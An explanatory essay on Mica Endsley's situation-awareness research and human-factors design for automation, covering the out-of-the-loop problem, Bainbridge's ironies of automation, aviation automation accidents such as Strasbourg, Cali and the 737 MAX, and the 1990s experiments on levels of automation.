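# Endsley's design principles for keeping operators aware when tasks are automated

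## What operators lose when a task is automated

Mica Endsley's design principles are rules for automating part of a job, such as flying an aircraft or running a chemical plant, so that the operator still understands what is happening and can step in. Endsley, an American engineer, and her colleagues developed them from the 1990s on because people who supervise automatic systems often cope badly when they have to intervene.

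In a recent example, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of February 24, 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E came up behind it with BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free highway driving, engaged. BlueCruise steers and controls speed, and the driver remains responsible for everything else, including spotting hazards, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles*. Seconds before the impact, the Ford's driver was looking at the car's central touchscreen, according to Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Were Likely Distracted*. The Ford hit the Honda at 74 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Oversight* reported that neither the Ford's driver nor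 BlueCruise had braked or steered.

In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to this crash and to a similar one in Philadelphia eight days later. The Honda was hard to see. A driver who avoided it told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working, Newsday reported. An attentive driver in the Ford might not have stopped in time, but the driver who avoided the Honda was watching the road.

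### Situation awareness and how to measure it

The Ford's driver lacked what Endsley calls situation awareness. Her 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what matters in a situation, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is projecting what comes next. Suppose a driver on a residential street sees a ball roll out between two parked cars. Seeing the ball is level 1. Realising that a child is probably playing behind the cars is level 2, and expecting the child to run out after the ball is level 3. A driver can have the lower levels without the higher ones, but needs level 3 to brake early.

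The idea of situation awareness caught on in aviation because so many accidents seemed to fit it. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the slides for a talk in London in 2000, Endsley counted poor situation awareness as a major cause in 88% of the major airline accidents between 1989 and 1992 that involved human error. That figure needs some care, since an analyst who knows how a flight ended can nearly always find something the crew failed to notice. Some researchers doubt that the term names a single thing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, cites Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who argued in 1995 that the term is just a label for a variety of mental activities.

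Endsley answered such doubts partly with a way to measure situation awareness. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a person works in a simulator until the researcher freezes it at an unpredictable moment and asks questions that cover all three levels. An air traffic controller might have to say which aircraft are in the sector, which have strayed from their assigned altitude, and which two will come too close to each other if nobody acts. The researcher scores the answers against what was happening in the simulation, then resumes it.

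In two 1995 studies, Endsley tested whether SAGAT's freezes change the behaviour under study and found that they did not. Other reviewers remain concerned that stopping a task may alter the awareness being measured. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a later count by Endsley, in which SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. Endsley was evaluating a method she had invented, but the 2026 review also concludes that SAGAT has the most extensive evidence of validity among the 38 tools it covers. There is less evidence of SAGAT's reliability, and the results are mixed.

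People's ratings of their own awareness are a poor guide to what they know, although questionnaires are easier to run than tests that need a simulator and frozen screens. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, summarised in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), Endsley found a very poor correlation between these ratings and objective measures of awareness. People cannot rate what they have failed to notice, and their ratings seem to follow their confidence and how hard the task felt. A good outcome can also raise a rating even when the person understood little of how it came about.

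In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites in the 2023 paper, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent and 15% reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley attributes these mixed results to awareness becoming more variable. A driver using Autopilot has more time to look around and may sometimes see more than before, but at other times may barely be watching. If drivers cannot tell which state they are in, they will not know when to pay more attention.

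Better awareness tends to go with better performance, but researchers dispute how closely. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised a synthesis in which Endsley had scored and selected published results by their statistical significance. Such selection makes any link look stronger than it is, because it leaves out weak and null results. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. That seems about right, since performance also depends on other factors. For example, a pilot may understand a situation perfectly and still lack the skill or the time to get out of it.

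### The out-of-the-loop problem

Someone who controls a machine by hand works in a loop: they see a change, act on it and see the result. When automation handles part of that loop, the person overseeing it is slow to notice a problem and to understand it well enough to take control. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) attributed it to a possible loss of skill and to a loss of situation awareness. They proposed three causes for the loss of awareness.

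Operators can lose vigilance and become complacent when a task is automated. People are bad at watching for rare events. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from the 1940s to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display. A complacent operator, by contrast, could go on checking but sees no need to. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes a definition of complacency from a US aviation incident reporting system, which refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Such an assumption may seem unjustified only in hindsight, since a driver whose car has kept its lane for hundreds of hours has fairly good grounds for expecting it to do so for another minute.

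Automation also changes or removes the feedback that reaches the operator. A person who steers by hand feels the wind through the wheel, but loses that cue when a machine steers and corrects for the wind. Bainbridge described a worse case in process control, where an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal while the controller makes larger and larger corrections, and by the time a trend becomes visible, the process may be beyond control.

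The remaining cause is the shift from active to passive processing of information. Bainbridge's account of plant operators helps explain why this shift should matter. Operators who control a process by hand keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have made about it, which are far more useful than the raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and she noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who only monitors the process never has to build this picture, and so has very little information to act on when they must take over in a hurry.

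Endsley and Kiris judged passive processing to be the most likely cause of lost awareness in their experiment, in which an expert system took over a navigation task. If they are right, the operator has to keep some of the work to stay aware. Clearer displays can restore lost feedback and alarms can make up for some lapses of attention, but neither gives the operator a reason to think the problem through.

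### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to get rid of them. The designer automates whatever they can and leaves the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

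Automation leaves the operator with the hardest cases and takes away the practice that would help with them. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators make very few adjustments, and the output moves there smoothly. Inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Such skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual.

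Knowledge fades in much the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mostly by controlling it and seeing what happens. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

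Bainbridge called human supervision of automated decisions an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, taking more factors into account, and then asks a person to check that it decides correctly. The person cannot do this in real time, and can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

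She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She also argued that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways, and that a process should shut itself down if stopping it is simple and cheap. She thought making operators keep a log was only a partial remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

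Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's studies and on observation of plants, and her paper contains few numbers. Some of the evidence she cites complicates the argument. In work by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young, manual control gave better overall performance when people had a single thing to control, but an autopilot gave better performance in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. Bainbridge took this to mean that automatic help is best used when workload is high. Even so, her main claims have held up well. Forty years later, Endsley (2023) pointed to reports of lost manual and decision-making skills in aviation and driving. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley had already generalized the final irony as the automation conundrum, which holds that the more capable and reliable automation becomes, the less able its overseers are to take over.

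### Levels, stages, degrees and modes

The oldest measure of how much of a task the machine does is the level of automation, which runs from fully manual to fully automatic. For a decision, a machine at a low level might list the options. At successively higher levels, it recommends one option, carries that option out if the person agrees, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without asking.

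A single scale of this kind runs together things that may affect the operator quite differently. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed a model with four stages of automation, according to which part of the work the machine does. A car's collision system can serve as an illustration:

| Stage | What the machine does | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gathering information | Senses and records | Radar and cameras pick up an object ahead |
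| 2. Interpreting it | Works out what the data mean | The system calculates that the car will hit the object in three seconds |
| 3. Choosing an action | Recommends or decides | The system selects hard braking |
| 4. Carrying it out | Acts | The system applies the brakes |

Each stage can have its own level of automation. One car may fully automate the first two stages and leave the braking to the driver, who hears a warning tone, while another may automate all four stages.

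Degree of automation combines level and stage. It rises when the level goes up at any stage or when automation extends to a later stage. The car that brakes by itself thus has a higher degree of automation than the car that only warns. These two are easy to rank because the first does everything the second does and more. A system that interprets everything and recommends nothing is much harder to rank against one that interprets little but offers advice. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends a model of trade-offs based on degree of automation against David Kaber, who had questioned its usefulness in design.

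A mode is a state of the system in which the same input or event produces different behaviour than it would in another state. The caps lock key switches a keyboard between two modes, and most people have made the mode error of typing a password in the wrong one. Endsley's slides list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible mode error. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

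Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Designers often automate to reduce it, but automation does not do so reliably. Endsley's slides cite a 1985 study by Earl Wiener in which pilots of automated aircraft reported that their workload in the critical phases of flight was unchanged or higher. They also cite later work in which people rated plain monitoring as demanding. High workload does seem to harm awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But removing work does not in itself solve the problem if it leaves the operator watching a screen for half an hour while nothing happens.

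## Cockpits of the 1980s and 1990s: automation that acted without telling the crew

In the 1980s airlines began to fly aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The core of these cockpits is the flight management system. Once pilots enter a route with its altitudes and speeds, the system can steer, climb, descend and set the engine thrust for most of the flight. Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on years of interviews, surveys and simulator studies with airline pilots. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, they described this automation as "strong but sometimes silent". It could carry out long sequences of actions on its own, and the crew saw few signs of what it was doing or would do next. Their NASA colleague Charles Billings had argued in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that pilots can command an aircraft only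 if they are involved in flying it, and can be involved only if they know what the automation is doing.

### Norman's case for feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that such problems arose because automation was intelligent enough to take over the pilots' work, but not intelligent enough to handle every abnormality or to comment continually on what it was doing, as people working together do. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. Many people in the 1980s instead blamed the problems on "overautomation".

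One of Norman's examples is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. In his account, the outer right engine slowly lost power, which would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

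According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the flight engineer soon saw that the engine's gauges were not responding to the throttle, and told the captain that it had flamed out. The captain left the autopilot on while the crew tried to restart the engine and the aircraft lost speed. The autopilot could work only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, not the rudder, which a pilot would normally use against uneven thrust. When the captain switched it off to lower the nose faster, the aircraft rolled further to the right and went out of control in cloud. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, and two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and it listed overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

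So the crew did know about the engine, but they seem not to have realized how much correction the autopilot was applying to hold the aircraft level, or how little more it could apply. That still fits Norman's argument, although a captain watching his instruments could have seen the aircraft start to bank.

Norman supports the argument with a thought experiment. Imagine one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are a kind of automation. But if the first officer had to turn the wheel further and further to keep the aircraft level, he or she would probably mention it, and the two pilots would look for the cause. The autopilot makes the same corrections without alerting the crew.

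A captain's report from 1987 describes a flight that nearly shows both sides of this comparison. At 35,000 feet, the second officer said he was feeding all three engines from tank 2, but the level in tank 3 was dropping and he did not know why. While the second officer went to look at the wing from a cabin window, as the captain had asked, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting an imbalance that had reached about 2,000 pounds.

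The turned wheel had been in front of both pilots the whole time, because this kind of autopilot moves the pilots' own controls, but nothing drew their attention to it. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the report of the original flight.

Norman's remaining case, which involves no automation, is the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod. The captain, who was flying, had become incapacitated and possibly died. The first officer remarked that the approach was too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise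 and correct the problem.

Norman takes this as evidence that silence causes the harm, whether a person or a machine is flying. It also shows a weakness in his comparison, because human crews do not always talk to each other, and the first officer on Cape Cod spoke up but did not act on what he had noticed.

Norman explained that feedback was missing because the automation works without it. An autopilot that holds an aircraft level meets its specification even if nobody in the cockpit knows how it is doing so. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to supply good feedback. Any competent programmer could write a warning for a wheel turned too far, but the next incident would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly.

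### Mode errors and automation surprises

The lack of feedback matters more when a system can change its own behaviour. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident in Degani's car. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. No light in the car showed that it was. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down for the turn at the end. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and Degani lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was empty.

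The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and waiting for the speed to fall. To know what would happen next, even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have had to remember pressing a button ten miles back. This is a good argument for feedback over training, since training could not have shown him which state the system was in.

Woods and Sarter call such events automation surprises. In the cockpit, one typically starts when a pilot makes a wrong entry or the system changes mode by itself, so the system will no longer do what the pilot expects. A display usually shows the true state, but crews seldom notice the mismatch until the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where its descent should begin. They usually recover without consequences, but sometimes they have too little time left to do so.

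That may be what happened near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, when an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching the airport in cloud. The procedure called for a descent at 3.3 degrees, which at the aircraft's speed meant losing about 800 feet per minute. A320 pilots set both the angle and the vertical speed through the same display window, and the active mode determines which one the number stands for. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, pointed out that two such targets look almost alike on the display, although nobody would confuse them if they were spoken aloud. The pilot has to check a separate indication to know which mode is active.

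The aircraft began its descent in the right place, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon at Strasbourg, but descended too fast, at 3,300 feet per minute. Two miles later, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. At that rate, the drop from 5,000 feet to the point of impact takes about three-quarters of a minute. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

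According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the cockpit conversation indicated that the crew intended an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the inquiry did not conclusively establish that they had selected the vertical speed mode by mistake. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* nevertheless presents the mode error as a fact. The inquiry's findings, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, also describe how busy the crew suddenly became. They had relaxed while the controller guided them by radar, and the guidance left them badly placed for the approach. They then had to correct their course, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent all at once, and they never corrected the abnormal descent rate. Airbus later changed the display window so that a vertical speed appears with all four digits.

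American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 after a pilot selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight management computer. The crew had accepted a more direct approach at short notice, at night and in a mountain valley, and were in a hurry. They wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled "R". A pilot entered "R" and took the first beacon on the list, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The Boeing 757 turned left towards the mountains while still descending. By the time the crew noticed and turned back, high ground lay between them and the valley. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

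Cali was an automation surprise, since the crew discovered the wrong entry only from the aircraft's turn, but it was not strictly a mode error, because the system flew to the beacon the pilot had selected. The Colombian inquiry mainly faulted the crew for pressing on without knowing where they were. It also listed among the contributing factors that the computer and the charts named beacons differently, and that the computer removed the route's intermediate points from the display when a pilot selected a direct course. Two of Endsley's later design principles are to limit the number of modes and to make them obvious. These might have helped at Strasbourg but would have done little at Cali.

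### What pilots knew about their own automation

Accident reports are weak evidence for a general claim about cockpits because they cover so few flights. Sarter and Woods therefore sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had flown another glass cockpit before, 42% reported surprises, compared with 72% of the rest, but the first group had only 19 members. The true figures for the airline may well be lower, because pilots who had had trouble with the automation were probably more likely to reply.

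Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, a pilot selects a rate of climb or descent so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range. To protect the speed, the system drops the selected rate and switches to another mode, and the aircraft's vertical speed changes abruptly without further input from the crew.

In another report, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then did not start its descent at the point shown on the display, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

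Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or building a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse in the unusual situations.

Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, pilots must disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the throttles forward again after they pull them back. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the other four thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it. Pilots might have to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic, but seven knew no way to do so once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's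 guidance beams. The researchers also cut the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indication disappeared from the instrument the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to realise what had happened.

The two groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks, so many of the gaps remained even after hundreds of hours of line flying. Sarter and Woods thought that pilots get by with a few familiar modes and have little reason to explore the rest.

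These results do not show that better feedback would have solved the problem, because no group of pilots flew with better displays. The missed signal is fairly good evidence against the display, but the pilots' answers about the autothrottle show a gap in knowledge that a course might fill. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Robert Mauro distinguishes surprises caused by misunderstanding the system from those caused by poor information about its state, and argues that no single remedy can work for both.

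### Automation as a team player

Woods and Sarter tried to turn Norman's comparison with a human crew into requirements. They wanted the automation to show when it is having trouble, as in turbulence, and when it is taking extreme action or approaching the limits of its authority. A simple alarm does this badly because its threshold often triggers it too early or too late. They suggested feedback that builds gradually as the situation worsens, much as a colleague might first mention a problem and later insist on it.

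They also asked for displays that highlight events and changes, show what should happen next, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. Their model of a good display is the moving map of an aircraft's planned route, which lets a pilot see immediately where the aircraft is going and whether that looks right. There was no equivalent for the vertical part of the flight, so pilots had to read small mode labels on the main flight display. One pilot told the researchers that changes could always sneak in unless you stared at it.

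Woods and Sarter distinguish between data being available and what they call observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to extract the meaning. They say a good display helps people notice more than they were looking for, which the turned control wheel in the fuel leak did not do.

Seeing what the automation is doing is of limited use if pilots can respond only by switching it off. Woods and Sarter compared such a system to a colleague who will do either the whole job or none of it. A pilot who spots a mistake then has to take over without help while the situation is getting worse. In *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* (2002), Klaus Christoffersen and Woods therefore paired observability with directability, people's ability to redirect part of what the automation is doing and leave the rest running.

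Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues went further in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). They argued that team members must be able to predict each other's actions, maintain a shared understanding of the task, signal when they can no longer do their part, and limit the effort that coordination takes. Both works set out requirements without testing them, and much of what Klein and colleagues asked for was beyond the machines of the time. Later researchers developed some of these ideas into models of agent transparency.

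Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and showed that aircraft makers had not fully learned the lesson. A system called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Indonesian crew did not know it existed. A wheel beside each pilot's knee turned whenever MCAS moved the tail, but those wheels also turn in normal flight.

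The Ethiopian crew had more information because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They followed the instructions and cut the power to the tail's electric motor, but then could not move the tail by hand at the speed they had reached. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high. Besides better information, the remedy included making the system less powerful, which fits Norman's view that some automation should be made simpler.

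### When feedback helps

The MAX crews had plenty of feedback but little idea which of it mattered. As well as triggering MCAS, the faulty sensor set off alerts about airspeed and altitude and a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. US accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would react to a false MCAS command, but without the other alerts that the same sensor fault would produce.

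Woods and Sarter had observed in 1998 that the more trouble there is, the more a crew has to monitor, think about and discuss, so a message from the automation tends to arrive when they have the least attention to spare. They warned against excessive voice alerts, frequent false alarms, and warnings that keep sounding while the crew handles something more serious. A tone that sounds every time the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's trim would be accurate but probably useless. Norman similarly worried that feedback could become a nagging "back-seat driver".

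In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Sarter had flight instructors fly a simulator whose automation sometimes changed mode without a command. The instructors detected more of these changes, and detected them faster, when a vibration on the wrist signaled them than when only a visual indication did. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks.

Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a continuous display in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007). Drivers in a simulator used a cruise control that maintains a gap to the car ahead but has limited braking. Some drivers had a display that showed how the gap and the closing speed were changing. In traffic, these drivers were more likely to switch the system off before it reached its limit, and they braked faster when it did.

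In both experiments, people could take in the feedback without stopping to read, and it concerned an event or limit that the researchers had chosen in advance. Neither experiment tested the harder problem Norman raised, an anomaly that nobody had anticipated. The simulator sessions were also eventful, which makes them a poor guide to the fifth hour of a quiet flight.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a reason to doubt that better displays are enough. Lee and Seppelt recount in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that the ship lost its GPS signal and the navigation system switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on course while it drifted many miles away. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. The display was poor, but the crew also disregarded other boats in the area, lights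 on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. These signs gave them enough information to question the chart, but they apparently saw no reason to.

Lee and Seppelt, like Endsley and Kiris, trace part of the problem to the shift from controlling a machine to watching it. Norman put more weight on complacency in a later essay about automated cars, where he wrote that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything.

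It is therefore unclear whether good feedback alone would keep a passive monitor aware. A co-pilot's remark works partly because the captain is used to answering it and taking part in the decision that follows. To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of taking part, an experiment would have to give everyone the same information and vary how much they decide for themselves. Endsley and her colleagues set out to do roughly this in the 1990s.

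## Experiments of the 1990s on keeping people involved in decisions

### A navigation task with an expert system

In their 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a car-navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In the manual condition, people made every decision themselves. With decision support, the system recommended an option, but the person chose and acted. At the next level, the system acted on its choice if the person agreed, and at the level above that, it acted unless the person objected. With full automation, it chose and acted alone. The expert system then failed, and people had to continue the task without it.

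After the failure, people who had worked with full automation were less aware and slower to decide than people who had worked by hand. Both effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, concluded from these results that people who stay involved in decisions keep more of their awareness and are better able to take over. Endsley contributed to the introduction of their report, so this is close to her own interpretation.

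People in the automated conditions took in about as many facts (level 1 awareness) as people working by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant (level 2). Endsley and Kiris therefore blamed passive processing, since people had evidently seen the facts without working out what followed from them. People should have missed facts as well if the automation had hidden information or if they had stopped watching.

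The experiment's design gives fairly good grounds for favoring this explanation over missing information, but weaker grounds for favoring it over complacency, because someone who trusts a machine may read the display without bothering to think about it. Endsley and Kiris did not measure how hard people were thinking, so they reached their conclusion by elimination. Lack of practice may also have contributed to the slow decisions, since by the time the system failed, people in the manual condition had made a series of navigation decisions themselves, while people under full automation had watched a machine make them.

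### Ten ways to share a task

In the 1995 experiment, the change from decision support to full automation meant that the person no longer made the decision or carried it out, so the experiment could not show which loss mattered more. Endsley and David Kaber, then a doctoral student at Texas Tech University, therefore divided the work into smaller parts.

There was already a ten-level scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Endsley and Kaber wanted a scale that would also suit piloting, air traffic control and advanced manufacturing, where people pursue several goals at once and many tasks compete for their attention. They identified four functions that these jobs share: monitoring displays to see how the system is doing, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They set out the resulting taxonomy in *Level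 of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999):

| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
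| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full Automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Kaber, in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (2000), matched five of these levels to rough equivalents in an airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Batch Processing resembles the modes in which a pilot sets a speed, heading or altitude and the autopilot flies to it. Decision Support resembles programming a flight plan into the aircraft's computer. Under Supervisory Control, the aircraft flies itself, but the pilot can intervene and enter a new plan.

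The table doesn't quite show a steady shift from person to machine, though the numbering suggests one. From level 6 to level 7, the machine takes over generating options, while the person regains sole charge of selecting among them. At level 8, the person again helps generate options but has no say in the selection. It is hard to say how level 8 is more automated than level 7, except that the machine makes the final choice.

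The table is useful because many of its rows differ in only one cell. Action Support and Shared Control, for example, are identical except that in Shared Control the machine also proposes options. An experimenter can compare the two to isolate the effect of the machine's proposals, which was impossible in 1995.

### The dynamic control experiment

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels on a computer task adapted from one by Sheridan and a colleague. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. A participant earned a reward for eliminating a box and received a penalty if it reached the centre first. Partly eliminating a box earned nothing. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so participants had to plan which ones to target.

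Kaber and Endsley gave an early account of the results in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). Thirty university students did four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times to measure awareness with SAGAT.

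Which level came out best depended on what the researchers counted:

| Measure | Best levels | Worst levels |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with in normal running | Action Support, Batch Processing | Manual Control and the levels with joint option generation did clearly worse |
| Boxes that reached the centre | Rigid System, Automated Decision Making (fewest) | Manual Control (most) |
| Recovery after a failure | Levels where the person handled boxes one at a time | Batch Processing, Automated Decision Making |
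| Understanding of the situation | Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control, Full Automation | All the others, including Manual Control |

In normal operation, people gained most from help with implementation. They dealt with many more boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing than under manual control. At both levels, the person did all the planning and choosing, and the machine helped carry out the decision or carried it out alone. Willems and Heiney add that performance at the most automated levels was also better than under manual control, but never as good as at levels where the machine assisted only with implementation.

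Who selected the option made little difference to performance. Decision Support, Blended Decision Making and Automated Decision Making differ only in whether the person, the person and machine together, or the machine selects, and performance was similar at all three. It was also similar at Rigid System and Supervisory Control, which differ only in who selects. These results fit poorly with a simple rule that people must make the final decision, because at least in this task, giving them that decision had little effect on the number of boxes they dealt with.

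### Why planning together went badly

People worked more slowly when the machine added its proposals to their own. They dealt with fewer boxes under Shared Control and Decision Support than at the corresponding levels where they planned alone. In the 1999 paper, Endsley and Kaber reported that generating proposals jointly was significantly worse than having either the person or the machine generate them alone.

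Kaber and Endsley suggested in 1997 that generating options may have overloaded people. That can't be the whole explanation, because people at the Action Support and Batch Processing levels generated every option themselves and did better. The extra work more likely came from comparing their own options with the system's. Willems and Heiney write that an air traffic controller with a decision aid has to compare the system's way of doing the task with their own and then decide whether to accept its recommendation. The advice is more information to deal with, and reading it takes time. If it is ambiguous or wrong, it may make the decision worse as well as slower.

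A person who plans alone can act on the plan immediately, and someone who only receives a plan can also act quickly, perhaps by not examining it closely. A person who makes a plan and then receives another has to reconcile the two. When boxes are rushing towards the centre of a screen, even a second or two of hesitation hurts performance. A second opinion might well help a planner with an hour to spare, but this experiment didn't test that case.

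Joint planning lowered the number of boxes people dealt with, but in at least one form it went with fewer boxes being overlooked. Automated Decision Making, where person and machine both generated options, was one of the two levels at which the fewest boxes reached the centre. Kaber and Endsley attributed this reduction to joint planning at the upper-intermediate levels. Overlooking less may matter more than handling more in a refinery or a control tower, since handling fewer aircraft per hour raises costs but forgetting one is dangerous.

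### Recovery and queued tasks

The ranking changed when the automation failed. People recovered better if they had been taking part in implementation, choosing boxes one at a time, than if they had left it to the machine. Automating implementation, which helped most while the system worked, therefore did the most harm when it failed.

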